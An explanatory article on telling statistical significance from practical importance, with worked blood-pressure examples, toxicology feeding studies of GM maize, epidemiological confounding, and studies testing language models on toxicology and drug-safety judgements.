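# Training AI models to tell statistical significance from practical importance in expert fields

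## Statistical significance, effect size and what a model is asked to judge

Readers of research often confuse statistical significance with practical importance. A result is statistically significant when data like it would be rare if there were no real effect. It is practically important when the effect, if real, is large and relevant enough to change a decision, such as whether to prescribe a drug, ban a food additive or choose one piece of software over another. A very large study can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter, while an important difference can go undetected in a small study.

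Researchers have long mistaken statistical significance for practical importance, and *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) cites a work from 1919 on the problem. It now concerns language models too, because researchers use them to summarise papers, review literature and analyse data, and a model can't do these tasks well if it misreads statistical results.

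### Two drugs and a threshold of 2 mmHg

Suppose researchers test a drug for high blood pressure. They randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, then compare the average pressure in the two groups, or arms. Pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), which is roughly how far a typical patient lies from the average. Before anyone sees the data, cardiologists agree that a difference under 2 mmHg would not change anyone's treatment. This threshold is the *smallest important difference*. The figure of 2 is invented, but interpreting any real trial requires a similar threshold. Researchers cannot calculate it from the trial data, because it depends on costs, side effects and what patients care about.

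The *effect size* here is the difference between the two averages in mmHg. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation to compare effects measured on different scales. With a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, a difference of 5 mmHg becomes 5/15, or 0.33.

Even a useless drug will produce some gap between the arms, because chance decides who lands in which. The standard error measures how big such chance gaps tend to be. With n patients in each arm:

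standard error = 15 × √(2/n)

Dividing the observed difference by the standard error gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. The *p-value*, calculated from z, is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the drug had no effect and the statistical model were correct. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant.

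Drug A's trial has 20,000 patients per arm. The standard error is 0.15 mmHg, so an observed difference of 0.5 mmHg gives a z of about 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.0009. Drug B's trial has 50 patients per arm. The standard error is 3 mmHg, so an observed difference of 5 mmHg gives a z of about 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.10. Drug B's observed effect is ten times as large as Drug A's, but its p-value is about a hundred times larger.

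Rearranging the formula shows why:

z = (difference/15) × √(n/2)

The first factor is the effect size, and the second depends only on how many patients the researchers enrolled. The p-value depends on the product of the two, so a reader who sees only the p-value cannot separate them. If the researchers had observed drug A's 0.5 mmHg effect in the small trial, z would have been 0.17 and the p-value about 0.87.

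A *confidence interval* shows the factors separately. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that the 95% is a property of the procedure. If researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval is in mmHg, so a reader can compare it directly with the cardiologists' threshold of 2 mmHg. Drug A's interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8, which excludes zero but lies entirely below the threshold. Drug B's runs from −0.9 to 10.9, which includes zero as well as 2, 5 and 10.

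Two more imaginary drugs complete the set of combinations.

| Drug | Patients per arm | Observed difference (mmHg) | p-value | 95% interval (mmHg) | Significant at 0.05? | Important (2 mmHg or more)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.0009 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | No |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.9 to 10.9 | No | Possibly |
| C | 500 | 5 | below 0.001 | 3.1 to 6.9 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.2 to 0.4 | No | No |

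Drugs B and D are both labelled "not significant", which hides the most useful information about them. Drug D's trial gives good grounds for thinking that there is no important effect, while drug B's trial leaves open whether there is one. Some results fit none of the four rows. For example, a difference of 3 mmHg with 500 patients per arm has an interval of 1.1 to 4.9, so the drug probably works, but its effect may or may not be large enough to matter.

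### Inflating and dismissing

A reader who goes by the label can err in two directions. One is to inflate a trivial effect, for example by reporting only that drug A is a proven treatment for high blood pressure. The textbook section *About practical importance and statistical significance* takes a real example of such an effect from a 2020 review of herbal weight-loss trials by Maunder and colleagues. People taking *Phaseolus vulgaris*, the common bean, lost on average 1.61 kg more than people taking a placebo (p < 0.001), but the smallest loss that counted as useful was 2.5 kg. Maunder and colleagues reported that the result was statistically significant but not clinically significant. A summary that kept only the first finding would be accurate but would mislead anyone trying to lose weight.

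The opposite error is to dismiss a possibly important effect by reporting that drug B does not work. McShane and colleagues point out that for a reader who starts with no view about which of two treatments is better, the probability that the apparent winner really is better equals one minus half the p-value. For drug B, that is about 95%. From the same starting point, drug B has about an 84% chance of a true effect above 2 mmHg, and drug A has almost none. A cardiologist would already have a view, and one who has seen many promising drugs disappoint would lower the 84%, perhaps by a lot. But "no effect" is a bad description of evidence like this under almost any starting view.

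The labels can also make the drugs seem to differ, since drug A "works" and drug B "doesn't". But the gap between their observed effects is 4.5 mmHg with a standard error of about 3, which gives a z of 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.13. By the usual threshold, the data do not show that the drugs differ. McShane and colleagues credit the general point to Gelman and Stern, who observed in 2006 that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one is often not itself significant.

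Much of the trouble with drug B came from the planned size of its trial. If a drug truly lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg, a trial with 50 patients per arm will reach significance only about one time in ten. Raising that to eight times in ten takes about 880 patients per arm. This is why McKinney and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many cases a study needs to detect a clinically important difference. Significant results from small trials also exaggerate the effect. With 50 patients per arm, an observed difference must be about 5.9 mmHg or more to count as significant, so if the true reduction is 2 mmHg, any significant reduction will be nearly three times that or more.

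### The American Statistical Association's six principles

In March 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) released a statement on p-values, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, presented to the profession. It contains six principles. In paraphrase:

1. A p-value can indicate how poorly the data fit a particular statistical model.
2. It is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, nor the probability that chance alone produced the data.
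3. Nobody should draw a scientific conclusion, or make a business or policy decision, solely from which side of a threshold the p-value falls on.
4. Sound inference requires researchers to report fully and openly what they did.
5. Neither a p-value nor statistical significance measures how big an effect is or how much a result matters.
6. Taken alone, a p-value is a poor measure of the evidence about a model or hypothesis.

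Drug A illustrates the fifth principle. The third applies to both drugs, and the small trial shows the problem with a sharp threshold. With 50 patients per arm, a p-value of 0.049 corresponds to a difference of 5.91 mmHg and a p-value of 0.051 to a difference of 5.85 mmHg. Some statisticians call treating those two results as different in kind *dichotomania*, an error McShane and colleagues found in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as in researchers. The third principle objects to relying solely on a threshold, so people may still look at a p-value, or even at a threshold, if they also look at other things before they decide.

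The "particular statistical model" in the first principle includes the assumption that the study worked as described. Suppose the blood-pressure cuffs in one arm of drug A's trial read 0.5 mmHg too high. A useless drug would then produce the same z of 3.3. Enrolling more patients would not help, because the standard error would shrink while the bias stayed the same, making the p-value even smaller. Judging importance therefore means asking where a difference came from as well as how large it is.

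Experts do misinterpret p-values. McShane and colleagues describe a study in which Haller and Krauss showed psychology students and academics a simple comparison with a p-value of 0.01 and six statements about what the result meant. All six were false, and Haller and Krauss told participants that possibly none was correct. None of the 44 students marked all six as false. Among the academics, 4 of the 39 who did not teach statistics marked all six as false, as did 6 of the 30 who taught it.

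### Many tests at once

The fourth principle, on full reporting, matters most when researchers run many tests. Suppose a study measures m outcomes, the treatment affects none of them, and the researchers test each at a threshold a. Each test has a probability of 1 − a of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the probability that all of them find nothing is (1 − a)^m, so the probability of at least one false positive is:

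1 − (1 − a)^m

If a study tests an inert substance on 20 independent outcomes at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real outcomes are often correlated (body weight and liver weight, for instance), which changes the exact figure but doesn't remove the problem.

How much evidence a single p-value of 0.03 provides therefore depends on how many other tests the researchers ran, which an abstract may not mention. A simple remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the chance of at least one false positive falls back to about 5%. But a stricter threshold also causes researchers to miss more real effects. In a trial with 50 patients per arm, it raises the difference needed for significance from 5.9 to about 9.1 mmHg. No formula can determine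 which error is worse. Toxicologists, who may measure dozens of outcomes in one animal study, have written their own rules for deciding when an isolated significant result is biologically relevant.

### What models learn from, and what their developers ask of them

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a large collection of books, research papers and internet text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the words that actually followed more probable. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on narrower material, which can be examples of good answers, preferences between competing answers, or rewards for answers that pass some check. During pretraining, the model learns to predict careless statements such as "there was no difference (p = 0.10)" as well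 as careful ones. If most papers report such results carelessly, the model would tend to learn the habit, though experiments are needed to establish whether a given model's errors come from pretraining. Post-training can correct the habit if the people or programs grading the answers can tell a careful reading from a careless one.

Anthropic publishes a long description of the character and conduct it wants from its model, Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses this document directly in training, including to generate training data and rank responses. The document, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), lists being "calibrated" among the qualities Anthropic wants in Claude. In statistics, *calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, so about 80% of the claims a forecaster puts at 80% should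 hold up. It differs from *discrimination*, the ability to rank true claims above false ones whatever numbers the forecaster attaches. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific body, and wants a model that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

That covers both directions of error, but a calibrated summary of drug A could still mislead. A model could correctly put the chance that drug A lowers blood pressure at 99.9% and leave a patient mistakenly believing that the treatment is useful. Anthropic's standard on deception addresses this problem more directly. It rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature", and "drug A significantly reduced blood pressure"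 could do several of these at once. Being vague doesn't solve the problem, since Anthropic also counts deliberately noncommittal answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 organises its guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This instruction applies when a researcher pastes in a p-value of 0.04 and hopes for good news. An August update had already clarified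 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A user who asks why drug A is such a breakthrough is supplying a premise of this kind.

Both companies present these documents as aims. Anthropic warns in the preface to the online edition of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may fall short of those aims. OpenAI, as Constantin reported, concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

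## Toxicology: guidance documents, feeding studies and model-assisted assessments

Toxicologists face the problem of multiple testing in almost every study. In a typical study, rats eat a substance for 90 days while control rats eat the same diet without it. Researchers weigh the animals every week. At the end, they weigh the organs, count the blood cells, measure enzymes, salts and fats in the blood, and look at tissue under a microscope. These measurements yield dozens of p-values. With 40 independent measurements, no real effects and a significance threshold of 0.05, toxicologists should expect two false positives on average (40 × 0.05) and have an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^40).

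They therefore need a way to decide which significant differences are signs of harm. In 2011, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, defined a *biologically relevant* effect as one that experts judge "important and meaningful for human, animal, plant or environmental health". This implies that the effect could change a decision. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) developed the definition into a procedure for EFSA's expert panels.

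Much of the procedure concerns whether an effect is *adverse*. Hardy and colleagues use the World Health Organization's definition, under which an adverse change leaves an organism less able to cope with further stress or more susceptible to other influences. An *adaptive* change is an adjustment without loss of function. For example, rats on a high-fibre diet develop a larger caecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine, without harm. The distinction isn't always clear. A liver that makes more enzymes to break down a chemical may be adapting, but the extra enzymes can change how toxic other chemicals are.

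### How toxicologists check a significant difference

Toxic effects usually grow with the dose, so if rats on a low dose differ from the controls but rats on a high dose don't, chance becomes a more likely explanation.

Toxicologists also compare the result with *historical controls*, which are undosed animals of the same strain and age from the same laboratory's other studies. Hardy and colleagues describe an experiment in which the control group is, by chance, at the low end of the normal range. A dosed group nearer the middle of that range then differs significantly from the controls, although its animals are normal by the laboratory's records.

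A chance finding is unlikely to recur, so toxicologists look for the same difference in the other sex and in other studies. A difference seen in only one sex can still be a real effect, because males and females can react differently to the same chemical. Toxicologists also look for other changes in the same organ. For example, damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, so a rise in those enzymes is more worrying if the liver is also heavier or looks abnormal under the microscope.

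Researchers can also stop dosing some of the animals and see whether they recover. But an effect can be adverse even if it is reversible. Hardy and colleagues give the example of a chemical that halts sperm production, which makes an animal infertile for a time.

These checks help establish whether a difference is real and whether it is a harmful kind of change. Its size also matters, and the threshold for concern can sometimes be based on biology. Eggshell thinning endangers birds at about 18%, when eggs begin to crack more often. For cadmium, EFSA chose the level of a urinary protein above which researchers had seen faster kidney decline and higher mortality. When experts can't agree on a threshold, EFSA recommends a default, which is a 5% change in the average for continuous measurements in animals.

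### Expert judgement and fixed rules

Regulators have changed their minds about how much of this to leave to experts. One example is the micronucleus test, in which laboratories dose rodents and count the immature red blood cells that contain stray fragments of chromosomes. Hayashi (2022), in *Regulatory genotoxicity*, compares three versions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guideline for the test.

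In 1983 the OECD counted a result as positive if it showed either a statistically significant increase that grew with the dose or a reproducible, significant increase at a single test point. In 1997 it told laboratories to consider biological relevance first and to use statistics as an aid, not as the only deciding factor. In 2016 it returned to statistical criteria, but a clear positive now had to show a significant increase over the study's own controls, a trend with dose, and a result outside the range of historical controls. Experts had previously judged the last two for themselves, and laboratories now calculated them.

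Hayashi prefers the 1997 version and thinks researchers should plot and examine all the data before running any statistical tests, but concedes that expert judgement appears less transparent and more subjective than a test. Hayashi also argues that, under either approach, researchers must define "positive" before the experiment, because the definition determines how many animals and cells they need. A laboratory that wants to detect a 10% increase needs a much larger study than one that only wants to detect a doubling.

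### Five feeding studies of MON810 maize

MON810 is a genetically modified (GM) maize that Monsanto developed to resist insect pests. GRACE, a research project funded by the European Union, ran five studies in which rats ate this maize, which the European Commission had asked for. All five took place at the Slovak Medical University in Bratislava. Schmidt, Schmidtke and colleagues (2016) analysed them together in *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences*. They worked at the German company BioMath, a German federal research institute, and universities in Germany and the Netherlands.

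In each study, one group of rats ate a diet with 33% GM maize, another ate a diet with 11%, and a control group ate a diet with 33% closely related non-GM maize. Two rats shared each cage, and the researchers analysed cage averages. The table shows the total number of significant differences from controls across both sexes. There were about 90 comparisons per diet in each study, except study C, which had about 60 because the researchers did not weigh organs at 90 days.

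| Study | GM variety from | Length | Rats per sex in each group | Significant differences, 11% diet | Significant differences, 33% diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monsanto | 90 days | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| B | Pioneer | 90 days | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| C | Monsanto | 1 year (results at 90 days) | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Monsanto | 90 days | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| E | Pioneer | 90 days | 10 | 3 | 4 |

About 10% of all comparisons were significant, twice what chance alone would produce on average. Most of the excess came from studies A and B. The GRACE partners looked for a cause in the composition of the diets, the laboratory equipment and the handling of blood samples, but found no evidence of one.

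Schmidt and colleagues then checked whether the differences recurred, and most did not. In study A, blood sodium in male rats was higher than in controls by 24 millimoles per litre on the 11% diet and by 19 on the 33% diet. These are large differences given a normal level of about 149, but the larger one came at the lower dose, and neither appeared in studies C and D, which used the same maize variety. Females on the 33% diet had significantly higher white blood cell counts than controls in studies B and D, but significantly lower counts in study E.

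No difference recurred in all five studies, but requiring that would be unreasonably strict. Schmidt and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a true difference of one standard deviation as 50% with 10 rats per sex in each group, 75% with 16 and 85% with 20. Multiplying the chances for the five studies gives about a 12% chance that a real effect of that size, present in every study, would reach significance in all five. It would reach significance in two or more about 97% of the time, so recurrence in two is a more sensible requirement. Schmidt and colleagues list seven differences that met it.

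The comparison with historical controls was weaker. The Bratislava laboratory had no earlier records of rats eating this much maize, so Schmidt and colleagues pooled the non-GM groups from the same five studies, 78 cages for each sex. They set limits one standard deviation above and below the pooled average, and about 80% of the GM group averages fell inside. But the control groups differed from study to study on nearly every measurement, and the researchers had kept extreme values unless there was a technical reason to drop them. One cage of males had nearly ten times the average level of the liver enzyme ALT. This widened the ALT limits for males so much that the upper one was twice the average and the lower one was negative, which is impossible for an enzyme level, so almost any group would fall inside them. Schmidt and colleagues call the limits rough estimates.

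The hardest case was a rise in ALT and a second enzyme, AST, in female rats. In study D, both enzymes were significantly higher than in controls on both GM diets, and the rise was larger on the 33% diet, at more than 70% for each enzyme. Both were also significantly higher on the 33% diet in study B, though by much less. Average AST in the two GM groups of study D exceeded the highest value in any of the 78 pooled control cages. The rise had therefore passed the checks on dose, recurrence and historical controls.

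Schmidt and colleagues nevertheless judged the rise not toxicologically relevant. Blood proteins that might change with liver damage had not changed, microscopy showed no liver damage, and there was no such rise in study E, which ran in parallel. The microscopy is the most persuasive evidence because it comes from the liver itself. Study E is less persuasive because it used a different maize variety and had only an even chance of detecting an effect of one standard deviation. Study C offers better support because it used the same variety as study D and twice as many rats, and neither enzyme was significantly higher at 90 days. The judgement looks reasonable on this evidence, but a more cautious toxicologist could have asked for a repeat of study D.

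For the rest, Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the great majority of significant differences appeared in only one study and were of questionable relevance.

### Effect sizes with equivalence limits

Counting significant results had failed to settle an earlier dispute. *Enhancing the interpretation of statistical P values in toxicology studies* (Schmidt, Schmidtke and colleagues, 2015) describes two analyses of the same 90-day study of another GM maize, MON863. Both teams found significant differences in the same 25 measurements, but Lemen and colleagues reported 10 more, and Séralini and colleagues reported a different 13. Séralini's team also counted 40 significant results in 494 tests, when chance alone would give about 25. These counts don't show how large the differences were or whether they would matter to an animal.

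Schmidt and colleagues propose showing the size of every difference in standard deviations, as in the blood-pressure example, alongside *equivalence limits*. These limits mark how large a difference can be before toxicologists consider it relevant. Each result falls into one of four categories, depending on where its 95% confidence interval lies relative to zero and to the limits. The blood-pressure drugs fit these categories if the limit is 2 mmHg.

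| Position of the 95% interval | Reading | Blood-pressure example |
|---|---|---|
| Includes zero and stays within the limits | No significant difference, and good evidence against a relevant one | Drug D |
| Excludes zero but does not lie wholly beyond a limit | Significant, but not clearly relevant | Drug A |
| Lies wholly beyond a limit | Significant and relevant | Drug C |
| Includes zero and crosses a limit | Not significant, but a relevant effect remains possible | Drug B |

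Many animal studies are too small to rule out a relevant effect. With n cages per group, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(2/n) standard deviations on either side of the observed difference. With five cages per group, as in studies D and E, it extends 1.24 standard deviations each way. Schmidt and colleagues set their limits at one standard deviation, so the interval would have crossed both limits even if the observed difference was zero. With eight cages, as in studies A and B, it extends 0.98 standard deviations and could fit inside the limits only if the observed difference was almost exactly zero. Taken one study at a time, most of the non-significant results for MON810 therefore did not rule out a relevant effect, as with drug B.

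The limit of one standard deviation, which EFSA had offered as an example, is open to criticism. Schmidt and colleagues in 2016 called it a working value that need not correspond to a real toxic effect. In the pooled controls, one standard deviation was about 7% of the average for final body weight in females and 106% for ALT in males. Few toxicologists would choose both as thresholds for concern. A limit in standard deviations also gets wider, in grams or units of enzyme, as the measurements get noisier, so careless laboratories are held to a looser limit.

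### The risk of dismissing real harm

Assessors can also use "not biologically relevant" to explain away real harm. The phrase rests on expert judgement, and the experts usually know the results when they judge. With so many checks to choose from, an assessor who wants to clear a product can often find one that an inconvenient difference fails. In study D, for example, a reader could cite the dose trend in liver enzymes as evidence of harm, or the normal tissue as evidence against it.

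The usual reply is that toxicologists should fix their criteria beforehand. Hardy and colleagues say that assessors should ideally decide what size of effect would matter before they answer the question, then calculate whether the key studies were large enough to detect it. They also cite OECD guidance against concluding that exposure had no effect solely because a result lacked statistical significance. If the limits are set in advance, neither assessors nor critics can move them later.

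Equivalence limits also guard against studies that are too small. Under a simple significance test, a laboratory can get a reassuring "no significant difference" by using too few animals. If it has to show that the whole confidence interval lies within the limits, using too few animals will make it fail.

Practice often falls short of this. GRACE could not set minimum relevant differences before its studies because the laboratory had no suitable historical data. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that assessors of beneficial effects, such as health claims for foods, don't usually set cut-offs in advance. Fixed criteria also can't anticipate every finding, and a toxicologist who sees an unexpected tumour should not ignore it because nobody had set a threshold for it.

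### Language models in toxicology and drug safety

Four studies published in 2026 tested language models on related work. None gave a model the results of an animal study and scored its judgement of which statistically significant differences were adverse, though one involved that judgement indirectly.

Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, asked ChatGPT to derive a permitted daily exposure for acetyl tributyl citrate, a plasticiser. A permitted daily exposure is the amount a person could take in every day for life without expected harm. To derive it, toxicologists choose a key animal study, find the highest dose that caused no adverse effect, and divide that dose by factors that allow for uncertainty. The result depends on which effects they count as adverse, and for this chemical they disagree.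 EFSA started from 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, because of mild effects on body weight and blood chemistry in rats. Other assessors start from 300, and part of the dispute is whether certain effects are adverse or adaptive.

ChatGPT, running GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2, also started from a dose of 100 in some runs and 300 in others, and the studies it cited in support varied. With one short prompt, repeated runs gave permitted exposures of 5, 20, 100 and 300 milligrams a day. With detailed instructions, they ranged from about 20 to 300. When the researchers restricted the model to a fixed set of documents, it still gave about 14, 25 and 100. The two usual starting doses differ only threefold, so much of the sixtyfold spread in the short-prompt results must have come from other choices, such as the uncertainty factors.

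Bassan and colleagues reasonably point out that some of this variation reflects real disagreement among toxicologists. But a user who asks only once gets a single figure with a justification, and may not learn that another run would have given a very different figure. They also found that the model covered the evidence incompletely and occasionally invented citations. They recommend splitting the work into steps and leaving the interpretation, including the choice of starting dose, to a toxicologist. Their exploratory case study covered one chemical and did not measure how often the model was wrong.

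In *ToxPipe*, Combs, Saddler and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on 474 multiple-choice questions from old professional exams, though some of those questions may have been in its training data. On open questions about toxic effects in rats it scored 0.56, which fell to 0.34 when the researchers added a search of toxicology reports and to 0.37 when they added a wider set of tools. Only 12 questions counted towards the rat scores, so the differences between them are uncertain.

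The scoring also can't detect overstatement. Three language models (GPT-5.5 itself, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku) checked whether each answer contained the points that experts expected, but deducted nothing for extra or false claims. Combs and colleagues also left most of the open questions out of the scores (243 of 300 about humans and 308 of 320 about rats) because they had no established answer for the chemical and type of harm in question. A model would be most likely to invent an effect on these questions.

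Toxicologists take a significant difference more seriously if they know a mechanism that could produce it. *ToxReason* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict damage to the liver, heart and kidneys from 193 chemicals and explain how it would happen. The models that predicted best did not always explain best. Among the models that received no worked examples or extra training, a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest prediction score, 65.7 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, but its explanations scored 4.5 out of 10. GPT-5.1 scored 60.1 for prediction and 5.5 for explanation. When Park and colleagues trained a small model with rewards for both prediction and reasoning, its prediction score rose from 61.8 to 71.4 and its explanation score from 4.5 to 5.6. Another language model graded the explanations, so those scores depend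 on how well it grades.

Drug-safety experts make a similar judgement when they decide whether a drug caused a patient's illness. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with a panel of experts on 337 pairs of a drug and a reported illness. The main categories were certain, probable, possible and unlikely. The experts found the task hard too, and in a first trial they did not agree often enough to proceed. They reached their target level of agreement only after discussing how to read the criteria.

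The models matched the experts' verdict in 58% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The lowest score is poor, because answering "unlikely" every time would have scored 61%. The most accurate set-up, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, did well on clear cases. Its judgements matched the experts' 92% of the time where they had said "certain" and 91% where they had said "unlikely", but only 28% where they had said "possible". It tended to replace that uncertain verdict with a firmer one, rating the drug as a probable cause in 32% of those cases and an unlikely cause in 41%.

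## Epidemiology: small associations in very large samples

Epidemiologists, who study disease in human populations, usually can't decide who smokes, sprays crops or eats bacon the way a toxicologist decides which rats eat a test substance. Instead, they compare people who do these things with people who don't. Some of their studies cover millions of people. In samples that large, even very weak associations become statistically significant, and something other than the exposure under study may cause them.

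### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose researchers run a cohort study, following two million adults for ten years. Half live beside fields where farmers spray a certain pesticide, and half live elsewhere. Over the decade, 1,100 of the exposed people and 1,000 of the unexposed people develop a particular cancer.

The ten-year risk of cancer is 11 in 10,000 for exposed people and 10 in 10,000 for unexposed people. The *relative risk* is the first divided by the second, or 1.10, and the *absolute difference* is the first minus the second, or 1 in 10,000. "A 10% higher risk of cancer" and "one extra case per 10,000 people in ten years" describe the same result, but the first sounds much worse.

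The relative risk leaves out how common the disease is. If 20% of unexposed people developed it, a relative risk of 1.10 would mean two extra cases per 100 people, 200 times as many as in the cohort. Confusion about the size of a risk can spread widely. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models communicate risk, attributes much of the resulting alarm to the agency's failure to explain that distinction clearly.

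The difference in the pesticide cohort is statistically significant. Its standard error is about 0.46 in 10,000, so z is about 2.2 and the p-value is about 0.03. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 extra cases per 10,000 people. If the risks were the same but each group had only 100,000 people, the p-value would be about 0.49. With ten million in each group, it would be about five in a trillion, though the extra risk to each person would still be 1 in 10,000.

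Few people would move house over a risk that small. But if ten million people live beside such fields, and the pesticide really causes the extra cases, it causes 1,000 cancers in a decade. A regulator could reasonably ban the pesticide, especially if farmers had a good substitute. The smallest important difference therefore depends on who is deciding and how hard the exposure is to avoid. A summary that called the effect negligible would be more useful to a worried resident than to a regulator.

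### Confounding

All of this assumes that the pesticide causes the extra cases. Suppose instead that it does nothing, but that smoking doubles the risk of this cancer, and that 20% of the people beside the fields smoke, compared with 10% elsewhere. The researchers should then expect these numbers:

| | Exposed people | Cases among them | Unexposed people | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
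| Smokers | 200,000 | 364 | 100,000 | 182 |
| Non-smokers | 800,000 | 727 | 900,000 | 818 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,091 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Among both smokers and non-smokers, the risk does not vary with where people live. The exposed group has more cases only because it has more smokers. Smoking is a *confounder* here, meaning a cause of the disease that is more common in one group than the other and is not a result of the exposure.

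If a confounder multiplies the risk by R, and a share p₁ of exposed people and p₀ of unexposed people have it, then on its own it produces:

relative risk = (1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

For smoking in this example, that is 1.2/1.1, or 1.09, which is nearly all of the observed 1.10. As with the faulty blood-pressure cuffs, a bigger study would lower the p-value, which is already about 0.047 for a harmless pesticide, without removing the bias. Recording who smokes and comparing smokers with smokers does help, but researchers can only do this for confounders they have thought of and measured.

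Defenders of tobacco companies could once make the same objection about smoking and lung cancer. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) describes how Cornfield and colleagues answered it in 1959. However large R is, the relative risk in the formula cannot exceed p₁/p₀. If smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer, a hidden factor that fully explained this would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found one. For a relative risk of 1.10, the hidden factor might need to be only 1.1 times as common.

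In 2017 VanderWeele and Ding turned this reasoning into a number called the *E-value*. It is the smallest relative risk that would have to link a confounder to both the exposure and the disease for the confounder to explain the whole association. For a relative risk (RR) above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value is about 17.5 for a relative risk of 9 and about 1.43 for a relative risk of 1.10. It is a minimum, so a confounder that exceeds it may still not fully explain the association. In the pesticide example, smoking doubles the risk and is twice as common among exposed people, but it doesn't quite explain the whole association because most people in both groups don't smoke.

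### The European Food Safety Authority's pesticide panel

A review for EFSA by Ntzani and colleagues linked pesticides to several diseases, including childhood leukaemia and Parkinson's disease. EFSA then asked its pesticide panel to examine the weaknesses of such research. Ockleford, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings* that the main weakness was poor measurement of exposure. Many studies relied on questionnaires about pesticides in general and could not establish which chemicals people had been exposed to, or how much. Most of the effects were also small enough that flaws in study design could have contributed to them.

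As in EFSA's general guidance on biological relevance, the panel asks whether a statistically significant effect is large enough to matter. It also noticed that people sometimes dismiss significant results as not biologically relevant but seldom decide that a non-significant result is relevant. If assessors do this routinely, judging biological relevance can only remove evidence of harm, and results like drug B's are never reconsidered.

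Ockleford and colleagues also expect critics who raise confounding to explain why a factor is likely to be a confounder and how far it could distort the result. Farmers, for example, are exposed to more dust, sunlight and livestock than other people, but a factor must be a fairly strong cause of the disease and strongly linked to the exposure being studied to distort the estimate much. They add that unmeasured confounding may explain a weak association but is unlikely to explain a strong one.

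Bias can also hide harm. Employed people tend to be healthier than the general population, so a study may find that workers who handle a toxic chemical are no sicker than average even if the chemical is harming them.

When the panel reported in 2017, it knew of no case in which epidemiological data had influenced the approval of a pesticide in the European Union.

### Weak associations in a US health survey

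The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) contains many associations of this kind. In each two-year round, the US government questions and examines about 10,000 people and tests their blood and urine. Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai (2026) combined ten rounds, from 1999 to 2018, in *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk*. They compared 619 exposures, such as pollutants, nutrients and smoking, with 305 *phenotypes*, which are measurable traits such as body mass index and lung function.

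This produced 123,774 associations. Of these, 5,674 were significant even at a threshold of about 0.0000004, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni correction*).

Most of these associations were weak. The median association explained 0.6% of the variation between people (a correlation of about 0.08), so knowing a person's exposure would barely improve a guess about the trait. Half of the pairs had data on more than about 7,500 people, and in a simple random sample of that size, a correlation of just 0.023 gives a p-value of 0.05.

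Confounding was common too. When Patel and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, income, education and ethnicity, 932 of 5,194 significant associations changed direction. For instance, people with more cadmium in their blood had a higher body mass index before adjustment but a lower one after it. A reader told only that the two were "significantly associated" would not know the direction of the association or whether cadmium affects weight.

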